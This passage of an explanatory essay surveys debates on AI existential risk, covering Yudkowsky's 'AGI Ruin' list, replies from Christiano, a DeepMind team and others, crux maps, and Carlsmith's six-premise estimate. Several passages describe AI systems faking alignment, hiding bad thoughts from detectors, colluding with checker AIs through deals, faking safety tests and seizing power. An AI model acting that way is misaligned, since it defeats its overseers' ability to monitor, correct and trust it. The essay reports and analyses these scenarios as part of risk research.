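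Karnofsky thought that avoiding egregious acts might be easy to learn, and that an AI could do excellent alignment research without much reflection on its own aims. Asked where his confidence came from, Soares said he had played a game in his head. He imagined a way for the AI to go wrong, an imagined opponent named a training example that should have prevented it, and he looked for another way. This makes his confidence hard for others to check. But Karnofsky, who had not understood the argument before, found it more reasonable than the theoretical arguments about coherent preferences he had heard for a similar conclusion. He called it a plausible way for alignment to be very hard, though he was not sure that his overall estimate of doom had changed.

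They also discussed what should change their minds. Karnofsky thought Soares should revise his view if, without disaster, an AI became the main contributor to alignment research roughly as good as the weaker papers on a list Karnofsky supplied. The AI would have to come from training methods like those of the time and still be "basically silly in many important ways". Karnofsky would revise his own view if AI was often the lead author of work as interesting as an average paper in *Science* or *Nature* and nothing comparable appeared in alignment. Soares thought the signal might be unclear, because he considered much of what others called alignment research hopeless.

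A later reviewer on LessWrong questioned whether an accurate imitation of a human would be safe, a premise that Karnofsky and Soares shared and so were unlikely to examine while looking for their crux. The reviewer argued that even an accurate imitation might be unsafe, since many people would abuse unlimited power. An imitation inaccurate enough to avoid this problem might be too inaccurate to be useful.

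LessWrong also built a feature for written conversations between invited people, introduced in *Announcing Dialogues*. In one of these, *AI Timelines*, Habryka brought together Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo of OpenAI and Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch for three hours. Cotra's median estimate of when AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs was 13 years away, Kokotajlo's was 4 and Erdil's was 40. All three took seriously a model that forecasts AI mainly from the growth of computing power. Erdil gave a 50% chance that in 30 years he would think the model had captured most of what mattered, and said that if he were sure of this, his forecast would be much like Cotra's. Much of the 27-year gap between Cotra and Erdil therefore came from how far he trusted the model.

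Kokotajlo conceded that he had been wrong to expect at least one laboratory to pursue the fastest route to AGI enthusiastically. He now thought that tedious practical work and a lack of conviction might hold companies back more than a shortage of computing power. At the end, the participants estimated how much particular milestones would change their forecasts. All of them would shorten their timelines considerably if AI became much better at transferring what it had learned to new tasks. A later reviewer of *AI Timelines* thought the discussion held up well, and reported that Kokotajlo and others had since run similar exercises that participants found valuable. The reviewer was not sure how many people had changed their minds.

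By 2025 some of these debates were recorded conversations, such as Doom Debates' *The AI Corrigibility Debate* (2025), in which Max Harms, a current MIRI researcher, and Jeremy Gillen, a former one, talk for more than two hours. Both regard superintelligent AI as an imminent threat of extinction, but they disagree about how to respond. Harms thinks the most plausible way to survive is to make corrigibility an AI's only goal, while Gillen doubts that an early attempt at this would make a superintelligence behave better. In November 2025, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, wrote a joint statement instead, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They come from two opposing camps, one expecting AI to transform the world radically within a decade and the other expecting more ordinary, gradual change.

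### What moderation added

One LessWrong commenter complained that the community had developed double crux and then failed to apply it systematically to the 2021 conversations, which the commenter thought could have ended with a short, precise account of the disagreements. The complaint is mostly fair. Soares moderated the conversations between Ngo and Yudkowsky, and they named cruxes when they came across them, but nobody had them list their cruxes separately and test each one.

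Conjecture's moderators were partly there to find cruxes, but they did not run the full procedure either. Wasil asked for probabilities, which quickly exposed a disagreement that an hour of discussing shared premises might have hidden. He also suggested possible cruxes for Shah and Leahy to accept or reject. Miotti intervened much less with Christiano and Alfour, who opened several threads at once and left many of them unfinished. Two hours was probably too short for them anyway, because they spent so much of it working out what the other meant. Alexander and Yudkowsky managed without a moderator, partly because Alexander was there to ask questions and was willing to drop a topic when he needed to think.

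A summary is easier to read than a transcript, but it can distort what people said. According to Conjecture's summary of the discussion with Christiano, he expects warning shots such as failed coup attempts. In the transcript, he says failed takeovers are not that likely and expects high-profile failures that are only analogous to them. Readers can catch the discrepancy because Conjecture published both. Karnofsky and Soares approved their summary together, which makes such errors less likely, but readers cannot see which arguments either of them tried and abandoned.

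## Written replies to the same list of arguments

The 2021 and 2022 conversations are hard to compare because the participants chose their own topics and Yudkowsky chose his points to suit the person he was talking to. Ngo and Shah faced different versions of the case for doom, and when either didn't answer a point, readers can't tell whether he accepted it or didn't get to it. If several people reply to the same numbered list, readers can look up what each thought of any one claim.

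In June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, which gives 43 reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. He had given up looking for an order that would suit all his readers, because people have different reasons for optimism and want theirs addressed first. MIRI's *AGI Ruin* is a later, edited version.

### The 43 points

Yudkowsky would have settled for a powerful AGI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, a weaker demand than many readers assumed. He did not ask for proof of safety or an AI that shared human values exactly. He also thought the problem was solvable in principle, and compared the missing solution to a change in the design of neural networks. For decades most networks used a complicated function called a sigmoid, until researchers adopted a much simpler one that worked better. He thought alignment might have equally simple answers,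 but expected people to attempt it with more complicated methods that worked less well.

Points 1 to 9 argue that nobody can avoid the problem. AI will not stop at human level, just as DeepMind's AlphaZero surpassed everything people knew about Go after about a day of playing against itself. An AI much smarter than people would not need an army, because it could email DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, then persuade someone to mix the proteins into a microscopic factory. Two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, so someone must perform a pivotal act. Developers therefore have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system that could kill everyone. Yudkowsky thought practically all the danger came from this requirement.

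Points 10 to 15 concern the step from safe training to dangerous use. In one of them, Yudkowsky tried to estimate how much people can learn beforehand. He argued that weak systems will not deceive their developers by pretending to be aligned, so this problem appears only at some higher level of ability. If we know nothing else and guess that it appears about halfway through the sequence of problems, then about half the problems of superintelligence will appear only after it. He also expected that fast gains in ability would break many safeguards at once.

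In points 16 to 24 Yudkowsky argues that training does not reliably give an AI the goal its developers had in mind. An AI trained on rewards can also earn them by deceiving or replacing the people who give them. Even honest raters make systematic errors, and an AI that learns to predict their ratings will learn the errors too. Yudkowsky thinks abilities are easier to train into an AI than goals because "reality hits back" at a wrong belief, but nothing corrects a goal that matches the developers' wishes only in the cases they tested. Developers could try to give an AI goals so good that it never needs correction, but he argues that human values are too complicated to get right on the first attempt. They could instead try to build an AI that accepts correction, but he compares this to taking a system that has mastered arithmetic and teaching it that, as a special case, 222 + 222 = 555.

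In points 25 to 36, Yudkowsky argued that checking the AI won't save us. He said that training a model against a tool that detects bad thoughts partly teaches it to hide them, as Alfour also argued later that year. He also said that using one AI to check another fails once both are clever enough to make a deal. For example, an AI that secretly wants to make staples could offer half the universe to a checker that secretly wants to make paperclips. In the last seven points he criticised the field, saying that most safety researchers chose problems on which they could appear to succeed, and that a world likely to survive would already have a plan.

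The list mixes observations about existing methods, forecasts about much stronger systems and judgements about colleagues. Someone could accept most of the observations and still be fairly hopeful.

### Christiano's reply

Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) answered later that month with 19 agreements and 27 disagreements, most of them stated without argument. Among the agreements, he thought there was a good chance that AI would deliberately and irreversibly disempower humanity, possibly in an abrupt coup. He expected the world to become unrecognisable within years of feeling a large impact from AI, with a real chance that it would take only months. He doubted that any reward people could compute would be safe for an arbitrarily capable AI to maximise. He thought no existing alignment plan had a particularly high chance of working without a lot of revision.

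Christiano did not rank his disagreements with Yudkowsky, but he called the distinction in the first one "very important". He agreed that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but denied that they can learn nothing useful from earlier failures, and he accused Yudkowsky of equivocating between the two claims. He said researchers already had small-scale models of alignment failure, and standards for understanding neural networks that they could not yet meet. He thought the danger came more from institutions than from the science, because nothing forces a company to solve these problems before it builds AGI.

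The disagreement he returned to most often, on which at least half a dozen of his 27 points depend, was about the order in which AI will gain abilities. He expected AI to help with research, including alignment research, well before it could overpower anyone. He also thought training would remove any AI that hid its abilities, because developers keep selecting for impressive results. Ngo had expressed the same hope in 2021, but without this mechanism. Selecting for impressive results works against an AI that hides its abilities, but not against one that does impressive work while hiding its goals.

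Christiano's third complaint was that Yudkowsky raised good considerations but drew conclusions far stronger than they supported. Yudkowsky treated MIRI's failure to find a formula for corrigibility as a sign that the approach was unworkable. Christiano thought it was weak evidence, because MIRI would probably also fail at most problems that established fields routinely solve. He said that if Yudkowsky's intuitions had earned support over twenty years, Yudkowsky should be able to use them to predict better than other people, and he offered to compete on any question Yudkowsky chose.

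Ngo, commenting on the reply, agreed with much of it. He thought Yudkowsky would find ideas such as consequentialism easier to explain if he understood them well enough to justify his confidence. Another commenter had privately listed his own disagreements when Yudkowsky's list came out, and found 11 of them in Christiano's, which is better evidence of a shared view than if he had agreed only after reading Christiano's. Yudkowsky answered him, "Why privately?!", and urged people who thought they had solutions to speak up. Christiano also agreed that he had been wrong on one detail after a commenter questioned it. He had written that AI would make human contributions to alignment obsolete well before it understood much of the world better than people do.

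### Eight ratings from DeepMind

In August 2022 Victoria Krakovna published *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. Eight members of the team rated each of the 43 points "agree", "mostly agree", "unclear", "mostly disagree" or "disagree", and many added comments. Krakovna's summary lists 9 points that drew the most agreement, 4 that drew the most disagreement and 16 that divided the team. It leaves the other 14 ungrouped.

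The arguments the team agreed with most include some of the most alarming. Members largely agreed that an unaligned superintelligence could easily take over, that training on an exact score does not produce an AI that pursues that score, and that corrigibility is at odds with consequentialist reasoning. One member who mostly agreed about corrigibility did not despair, because they thought developers may be able to avoid building systems that reason in a purely consequentialist way.

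The team rejected the idea of a pivotal act most firmly. They agreed that the period of danger has to end, but not that a small group has to end it with one drastic action. They also rejected Yudkowsky's claim that people confuse the two approaches to alignment, his doubt that anyone can teach others to notice lethal problems, and his view that a surviving world would have a plan.

The team was divided over whether governments or companies could cooperate to avoid building AGI, whether narrow AI could help them do so, and whether AI abilities would improve sharply. Members also disagreed on whether people could check any AI output powerful enough to save the world. One member thought they could, arguing that checking an answer is easier than producing one. Christiano gave the same reason. The team drew seven cruxes from these disputes, including whether AI would become useful for alignment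 or cooperation before it became capable of advanced deception.

The sample was small, with eight people from one team at one company. They were also not independent of Christiano, since several of their comments refer to his numbered disagreements. Krakovna sorted each row of ratings from agreement to disagreement, so readers can't follow one person's ratings through the list to see which beliefs go together. Some team members rated short summaries rather than the original points.

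A more serious fault, which Krakovna noted, is that the scale allowed only one rating per statement. People often agreed with a statement but not with what Yudkowsky took it to imply about the danger. For example, Yudkowsky had argued that discovering a moderately strong AI's plan to kill us would not let us build a stronger one that had no such plan. All four comments on this point begin with "mostly agree", but one adds that such a discovery would massively change the debate about AI risk. More than a year later, Krakovna recommended separate ratings for the statement and the risk. She had hoped other groups would repeat the exercise, but as far as she knew none had, though a few people had asked for the template.

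### The 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Soares made their case to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. They argue that an AI may appear to follow instructions at first and then pursue any of a huge number of goals that nobody foresaw. For example, it might prefer to replace people with puppets, and no reward could have discouraged this because the AI never had that option in training. Since the great majority of these goals are incompatible with human survival, they conclude that we should expect the AI to be bad for us.

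*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* grants part of this argument but considers its conclusion overconfident. In one of the paper's hopeful scenarios, people build an AI able to replace human researchers, make sure that it is robustly aligned, and leave it to solve the remaining problems. The dispute is again over whether an AI able to do this work would already be too dangerous. The argument that an AI is likely to have bad ends because there are so many of them also has a gap. Most strings of letters are gibberish, yet language models mostly write sentences, because training does not pick strings at random. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers can check sentences in training but cannot check what an AI will do with options it has never had. The number of possible ends then matters little, and the argument depends on how training carries over to new situations, a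 question Shah and Yudkowsky had already failed to settle in 2021.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, liked the book more than he had expected. According to *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he called its first two parts the best available explanation of the basic risk for a general audience, though he would tell people to skip the third. He objected that the book leaves out counterarguments he considers critical. He expects the world to change in important ways before anyone builds superintelligence, and some of those changes could affect whether everyone dies. Christiano made a similar complaint in 2022, when he said Yudkowsky described what would happen if someone were magically handed an extremely powerful AI at that time. Even if the world is better prepared when superintelligence arrives, it may not be prepared enough to survive.

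In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) responded to the book because they found no single text that unified the AI safety community, and they regarded Yudkowsky as its central figure. They have a stake in the answer because they work at Mechanize, a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. They object that no evidence could count against such stories. Shah's objection is narrower. He told Wiblin in a 2026 interview that there was "no particularly compelling argument" that AI systems end up with catastrophic goals by default, but he still found the possibility plausible enough to justify a great deal of work to prevent it.

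The book does not answer such critics by name, which jdp complains about in *jdp reviews IABIED*. When critics say his theory doesn't fit the AI we have, Yudkowsky usually answers that most of his claims are about powerful AI, and that someone can know where a rocket will land without being able to predict its path. This is a reasonable defence, but it gives outsiders no reason to believe the theory, because they can observe only the AI that exists now.

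### The list in 2026

In *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* (April 2026), lc, a LessWrong writer who is not an alignment researcher, went through the original list again. He still agreed with most of it, but now had a much lower opinion of Yudkowsky's reasoning and a higher one of Christiano's. He thought the argument relied too heavily on vague phrases such as "sufficiently powerful" and "far out-of-distribution". Christiano had predicted that developers would train AI on small tasks with quick feedback and combine these abilities in large projects that at first involved many people. lc thought this described the AI of 2026 well.

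He did not always side with Christiano. Christiano had objected to the estimate that half the problems would appear late, because researchers could study deception in advance. As lc noticed, Yudkowsky had already allowed for this in the same point, provided that researchers correctly foresaw which problems to look for. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree only about how good that foresight is likely to be.

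The table compares the three responses on six points.

| Yudkowsky's point | Christiano, June 2022 | DeepMind team, August 2022 | lc, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6. Someone must perform a pivotal act | Misguided | Among the most rejected | Makes the situation look more hopeless than it is |
| 8. Skills we want bring skills we don't | No direct answer | Among the most accepted | Wrong in the way that matters |
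| 13. Many problems appear only at dangerous levels | Misleading or wrong | Divided | Agrees |
| 15. Fast gains will break many safeguards at once | Sharp gains are probably not coming | Divided | No such gains yet |
| 23. Corrigibility conflicts with planning | MIRI's failure is weak evidence | Among the most accepted | Undecided, since AI agents accept changed instructions |
| 30. People can't check a plan that would save the world | Probably wrong | Divided | Wrong |

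The disputed premises were much the same in 2022 and in 2025–26. Critics in both periods mostly accepted that a vastly more capable, unaligned AI would defeat humanity. But they thought weaker systems would probably do much useful work before it arrived, and that experience with those systems would probably teach researchers enough about alignment. The evidence did change, because by 2026 critics could point to AI agents in daily use.

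Defenders of the list did not find this evidence decisive, as the argument over point 8 shows. Companies were spending billions of dollars on training for particular tasks, and lc observed that models improved much faster at the skills they were given more training in than at others. He inferred that developers could train AI for safety tasks such as spotting reward hacking. Habryka replied that specialised training can take one skill only a little beyond a model's general level, so large gains in any skill come with gains in the others. He added that models were much worse at the conceptual research alignment needs than at writing software. They disagreed about how much training on software improves other skills. AI companies have probably measured this, but neither of them had the figures.

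Another commenter argued, much as Yudkowsky had in 2021, that abilities can improve gradually until one model is suddenly able to fake its safety tests. Another critic argued that Anthropic's tests for misalignment rely heavily on its models being unable to hide it, and that the company's own reports showed its assurance declining. lc, who had not read the reports, said this seemed very possible.

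Yudkowsky and Soares had moved away from one of the 2022 list's points, that people can't just decide not to build AGI. lc cited their 2025 book against it, since they now wanted governments to stop AI development by treaty. One commenter defended the list's wording, which had allowed that restraint could delay AGI, and could prevent it if progress in computer hardware and software stopped completely worldwide. The 2025 proposal takes up this exception, which the list had dismissed.

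### Byrnes on the two camps

Steven Byrnes, in *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate* (June 2026), contrasts the views of Yudkowsky and Soares with those of almost everyone who works on or studies large language models. Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligence to scheme against people because nobody has any idea how to prevent it. The others vary in how much they worry about scheming, and as a group they worry at least as much about AI helping terrorists make biological weapons or dictators hold power. Those who fear scheming usually expect it to come from careless programmers, malicious people or races between developers.

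The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If carelessness is the cause, a careful company with enough time could build superintelligence safely by improving present methods. If nobody knows how to build it safely, even a careful company will fail, and only a new idea or a decision not to build it will help.

Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about superintelligence. He thinks careful reasoning about its properties gives good grounds to expect a ruthless schemer unless someone invents a breakthrough in alignment. But he doesn't think this makes the language-model researchers simply wrong, and he criticises both camps. He gives what he calls his "true objection" to each camp and a separate complaint about how it argues within its own frame.

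The distinction between superintelligence and present language models also explains why lc's review persuaded only some readers. One person who reviewed it thought present models provide little evidence about alignment because he expects a different kind of AI to appear before AGI. lc expects systems like the present ones to keep improving gradually until they are "running the show", so he treats their behaviour as evidence about future systems.

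## Diagrams and probability models of the points in dispute

DeepMind's ratings show which of Yudkowsky's 43 points the team accepted, but not how the points depend on one another. Someone might reject the need for a pivotal act because they expect AI to advance slowly, or because they expect a low-overhead alignment method that everyone will use. The two reasons have different consequences for the other points. Researchers draw crux maps to show these connections.

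To make such a diagram, researchers collect the claims people in the field dispute and write each as a question. They draw an arrow between two claims wherever an answer to one should change someone's confidence in the other. Then they add the catastrophes people fear and the research agendas people favour, and connect each agenda to the claims that would make it worth pursuing. Two people who favour different agendas can follow the arrows back until they reach a claim they answer differently, which is a likely crux.

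Risk analysts already had tools that could do part of what a crux map does. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) uses fault trees, which start from an accident and work back to the combinations of events that could produce it, and influence diagrams, which also show the decisions that might prevent it. The model lays out how one kind of disaster could happen, but a crux map also has to include the views of people who think it won't.

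### Cottier and Shah's diagram

Cottier and Shah published their 2019 map, with notes on 15 hypotheses, in *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*. About half the hypotheses concern whether the first AGI will be an agent, meaning a single system that pursues open-ended goals. The main alternative is "comprehensive AI services", Eric Drexler's idea of many specialised systems that can together do what an AGI could. Several hypotheses bear on which is more likely, such as whether separate modules work better than one integrated system. Agents might also appear by accident through mesa-optimisation, in which training produces a system that is itself an optimiser with its own aim, as evolution produced humans.

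Other boxes cover the speed of progress, with separate questions about a jump before AGI and a jump after it. Two more cover whether present machine-learning methods will scale up to AGI and whether alignment needs a much deeper understanding of intelligence. The map also includes the broad basin of corrigibility and two kinds of failure. In an "inconspicuous failure", nobody can see the catastrophe coming. In a "creeping failure", small problems accumulate while the economic benefits of AI discourage people from dealing with them.

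If the first AGI is an agent, inconspicuous failure is more likely, because an agent blocked by one safeguard looks for the nearest strategy that nobody has blocked, and it may be deceptively aligned. A reader who expects an agent should therefore favour research that aims at near-proof that a system is aligned before anyone runs it. A reader who expects services instead can worry less about hidden failures, and may prefer to correct mistakes as they appear. Correcting mistakes this way takes time for trial and error, so a reader who expects a sudden jump to AGI has a reason to doubt that approach.

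People can choose the same research agenda for different reasons. According to Cottier and Shah, someone might choose foundational research because they doubt that machine learning will lead to AGI, or because they think it will but believe only deep insight can make the result safe. People with these different reasons would disagree about what would make them abandon the agenda.

The arrows stand for evidence or loose relations, not logical implication. Some carry a written reason, which a reader can reject while accepting both of the boxes the arrow connects. The arrows are the least reliable part of the map. When a reader asked why one ran from agentive AI to people being "economically outcompeted", its author was no longer certain of the original reason and could only reconstruct it. Another link was left out because it seemed too weak for the diagram's "clutter budget". In 2021 a reader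 rebuilding the map as a network of probabilities noticed that no arrow led from AI services to correcting course, although better tools ought to help people correct their mistakes.

Readers also pointed out that the map leaves out when AGI will arrive and whether AI developers will be careful by default. Shah expected institutions to fix safety problems properly, while people at MIRI expected them to patch over the symptoms. The reply agreed that this was a real crux.

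### The claims they left out

Cottier and Shah left out some premises that were important but seemed uncontroversial among people working on AI safety. Orthogonality is the claim that nearly any level of intelligence could be combined with any final goal. Complexity of value is the claim that no short rule captures what people care about. Goodhart's Curse is the tendency of a powerful optimiser to select the cases where the measure it optimises differs from what its designers wanted. The last premise was that people would deploy AI in settings where a failure could be catastrophic.

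Critics have since accepted much of this in principle but dispute how much it shows. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, noted that orthogonality concerns only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so the two could still be strongly correlated in practice. He did not find this reassuring, and argued that an AI programmed to lose at chess would not start to see that it ought to win as it grew smarter. But Leopold Aschenbrenner, who reviewed the report, thought that AI systems which escaped correction would probably have only subtly misaligned values, and that these might even be better than ours. Complexity of value has drawn a similar response. Someone can agree that human values are complicated and still give some probability, as Carlsmith did, to AI systems that "just do what you train them to do".

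Carlsmith also questioned whether deployment would be a single irrevocable step. He expected developers to try systems in limited settings first, learn what goes wrong and withdraw the systems' permissions when necessary. He still thought any given step could be the fatal one. By 2022, people had come to disagree about the omitted premises, mostly over how much they mattered in practice. An optimist like Aschenbrenner is hard to place on a map that leaves them out.

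### Turning the map into a calculation

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, or MTAIR, tried to extend the 2019 diagram and put numbers into it. Daniel Eth, David Manheim and Aryeh Englander led the team, which included Cottier. The Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University funded the first year. The team rebuilt the diagram in Analytica, a program in which each box can hold a quantity or a smaller diagram. An arrow from A to B means that information about A should change the probability of B, whether or not A causes B.

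The inputs include progress in computer hardware, progress in neuroscience, races between developers, and analogies such as human evolution. These feed into estimates of when high-level machine intelligence will arrive and how fast it will improve afterwards, which affect the estimated likelihood of two kinds of catastrophe: a misaligned AI or a coalition gaining a decisive advantage over the rest of the world, and people gradually losing control. Developers can prevent a misaligned system from causing disaster either by aligning it beforehand or by keeping it correctable and fixing it as they go.

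The team planned to ask experts for probabilities and then run the model many times, each time drawing random values from the experts' ranges and recording whether catastrophe followed. Users could substitute their own numbers or ask, for instance, how much more a particular alignment strategy would be worth if hardware improved faster than expected.

In August 2021 the team was still working on the map, and the numerical part was largely at the planning stage. The following June, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) described an initial software implementation that could take probability estimates. The team had made progress but had not yet carried out its plan to fill the model with experts' estimates and use the results to make decisions.

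Such models are hard to complete partly because they need so many probabilities. If the chance of a fast takeoff depends on five other claims, each either true or false, an expert would have to estimate that chance for all 32 combinations of answers. *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* describes a later project to automate building such models as Bayesian networks, which have a table of these probabilities for every claim. Automation could save much of the work of drawing the models, but someone would still have to supply credible probabilities.

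### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith avoided most of this difficulty by arranging his argument in a single chain. His six premises concern what will happen by 2070, and he estimated the probability of each on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true. The probability that all six are true is then the product of his estimates.

1. It will be possible and affordable to build "APS" systems. These outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. They make and carry out plans, and they understand what gaining power over people would do for them. Carlsmith gave this 65%.
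2. There will be strong incentives to build them. He gave 80%, because planning and awareness seem useful for many jobs. The remaining 20% came mostly from the possibility that collections of specialised systems will do those jobs instead.
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy. He gave 40%. Training selects for behaviour without directly controlling a system's objectives, but he expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems in advance.
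4. Some deployed systems will seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas. He gave 65%.
5. This will grow until people have permanently lost power. He gave 40%, since a disaster on that scale might also prompt an effective response.
6. Losing power in this way will be an existential catastrophe. He gave 95%.

The probabilities of Carlsmith's first two premises multiply to 52%. The third lowers this to about 21%, the fourth to 13.5%, the fifth to 5.4% and the sixth to 5.1%, which he reported as about 5%. He would have added a percentage point or two for disasters that don't fit all the premises. Using optimistic and pessimistic values for every premise, he got results from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

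### Where the reviewers differed

Open Philanthropy then asked others to estimate the same premises, and *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* collects the responses of those who agreed to publish. The company Good Judgment later put the premises to 21 "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. The table gives everyone's figures as percentages.

| Reviewer | 1. Feasible | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment harder | 4. Trillion-dollar damage | 5. Power lost | 6. Catastrophe | Overall |
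|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| Nate Soares | 85 | 100 | 90 | 95 | 95 | 100 | over 77 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Eli Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Ben Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Neel Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| Christian Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
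| David Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | none | 2 |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Anonymous computer scientist | over 99 | 50 | none | over 80 | far below 1 | far below 0.1 | below 0.001 |
| David Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |
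| Superforecasters, May 2023 | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 1 |

Soares's overall estimate is more than three million times Thorstad's. Reviewers agreed most about incentives, which only Thorstad put below 50%. They were furthest apart on how hard alignment is and on whether AI would go on to disempower everyone, and much of that spread comes from the two reviewers with the lowest overall estimates. The other ten differed most on when APS systems will be feasible (10% to 90%) and whether they will do a trillion dollars of damage (10% to 95%).

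Some of the most interesting disagreements are between people whose overall estimates are nearly the same. Wallace and the anonymous engineer both arrived at 2%. Wallace thought APS systems were unlikely by 2070 but very likely to do great damage if people built badly aligned ones. The engineer thought almost the reverse and trusted early warnings to prevent large failures. News that powerful AI was close should therefore raise Wallace's estimate a lot and the engineer's very little. Garfinkel and Aschenbrenner also gave similar estimates, of 0.4% and 0.5%. Garfinkel thought developers might easily select for AI that doesn't seek power, while Aschenbrenner accepted Carlsmith's figure for that premise and relied on people to correct the failures afterwards.

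The chain also shows how much each step contributes to a disagreement. Kokotajlo's six numbers multiply to about 44%, roughly 108 times Garfinkel's result. The largest gap is on alignment difficulty, where Kokotajlo's figure is five times Garfinkel's. Kokotajlo's figures are also about three times higher on the loss of power and two and a half times higher on feasibility. The two would probably learn more from discussing alignment difficulty than incentives, where they nearly agreed.

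Thorstad's figure depends mainly on the third and fifth premises. His review asked for a better positive argument for instrumental convergence, the claim that capable agents with very different goals will tend to seek power because power helps with almost any goal. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that none of the leading defences establishes a version of the claim strong enough for the argument that AI will disempower humanity. If he is right, the problem affects much more than one premise, because Carlsmith included strategic awareness in his definition of APS systems so that this claim would apply to them.

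The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much more optimistic about the last three. In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023), Carlsmith says he moved somewhat towards their estimates, but not heavily, because their written arguments had not persuaded him and he was unsure how much their record should count on questions decades away. He was particularly reluctant to defer on the sixth premise, to which they gave 40%, because he considered it largely a question of ethics, and a good record of predicting events is weak evidence of good ethical judgement.

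### Soares's objection to multiplying

Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, argued that multiplying the probabilities of several premises had pulled Carlsmith's estimate down. People who want to seem reasonable avoid extreme numbers. If they put something near 50% on each of *n* premises, the product is about 1 in 2<sup>*n*</sup>, which is 1.6% for six premises and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's estimate of 5% falls between the two, and Soares worried that Carlsmith's figures were "mostly an exercise in deploying the multi-stage fallacy".

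Soares thought later premises should often be close to certain given the earlier ones. If the first few stages of a story happen as someone predicted, that person probably understands what is driving events, and listeners should trust the rest of the story much more. Several stages may also share a cause. For example, a civilisation incompetent enough to deploy a dangerous system will probably also respond badly when the system does damage.

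Soares also objected to the way Carlsmith framed the argument, in which humanity avoids catastrophe if any one of several premises fails. He replied with a story in which survival needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. Someone who cautiously gave these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would conclude that humanity had only a 22.5% chance of survival. Lifland raised a related complaint in his review. He thought people should ask how likely the world is to reach a state where the danger is very low, since that makes it easier to notice how many developers would have to behave well.

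Carlsmith replied that some arguments do need many separate things to be true. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, multiplying the probabilities is right. He thought the skill was in dividing an argument where it naturally divides. Where a hidden factor links several premises, he would make that factor a premise too. He also doubted that survival strictly needs all three of Soares's conditions, because a research community that isn't very competent might still solve an easy problem. In a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he added that refusing to divide a claim can hide how much it requires.

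The reviews give Soares's point some support. He had suspected that he would commit the fallacy himself, and his six probabilities multiplied to about 69%, against 77% when he used three. Kokotajlo gave 65% overall, although his premises multiply to 44%. The superforecasters gave 1% overall, while their medians for the premises multiply to about 0.2%. All three gaps are in the direction Soares predicted. They are only rough measures, because the product of several medians need not equal the median of people's products, and Kokotajlo, like Soares, already had the fallacy in mind. Carlsmith checked his own estimate with a three-premise version, which also came to about 5%, but he admitted that he was used to thinking in terms of six.

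Even the largest of these gaps, a factor of five, would raise Carlsmith's 5% only to 25%, so most of his disagreement with Soares was about the world. When Carlsmith asked about AGI arriving after 2070, Soares said the odds would be much better, since most of his hope came from having more time. They also disagreed about warning shots. Soares thought few systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone, and he expected society to waste any warning it did get, as he thought it was doing with Covid. Carlsmith found the Covid example fairly compelling, but pointed to the strong reaction against nuclear power after much smaller accidents. He thought that if a rogue AI killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, research bans and intense international cooperation would follow. Soares agreed that this might change things but thought such a near miss very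 unlikely. The remaining crux was the size of the gap between the ability to do great damage and the ability to kill everyone. Carlsmith said he had already been considering a higher figure for the fifth premise because of this question.

### Bensinger's list of open disagreements

The open thread that ended the 2021 conversations produced a simpler map, a list of the important questions on which people in the field seemed to disagree a lot. Bensinger, who had also surveyed researchers about the risk that year, compiled it. *What is AI alignment about?* (2022), a blog post by an outsider to the debate, includes the list, which has five headings.

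| Heading | Questions in dispute |
|---|---|
| Alignment | How hard is it, and what kind of difficulty is it: like writing a secure operating system that works first time, or like the engineering side of the Manhattan Project? Which research directions and plans could work? |
| Deployment | What should developers align the first AGI to do? Should people plan for one large disruptive act, or for regulations and agreements that a few large actors adopt gradually? |
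| Spread of information | How much should researchers keep secret when an idea could also make AI more capable? |
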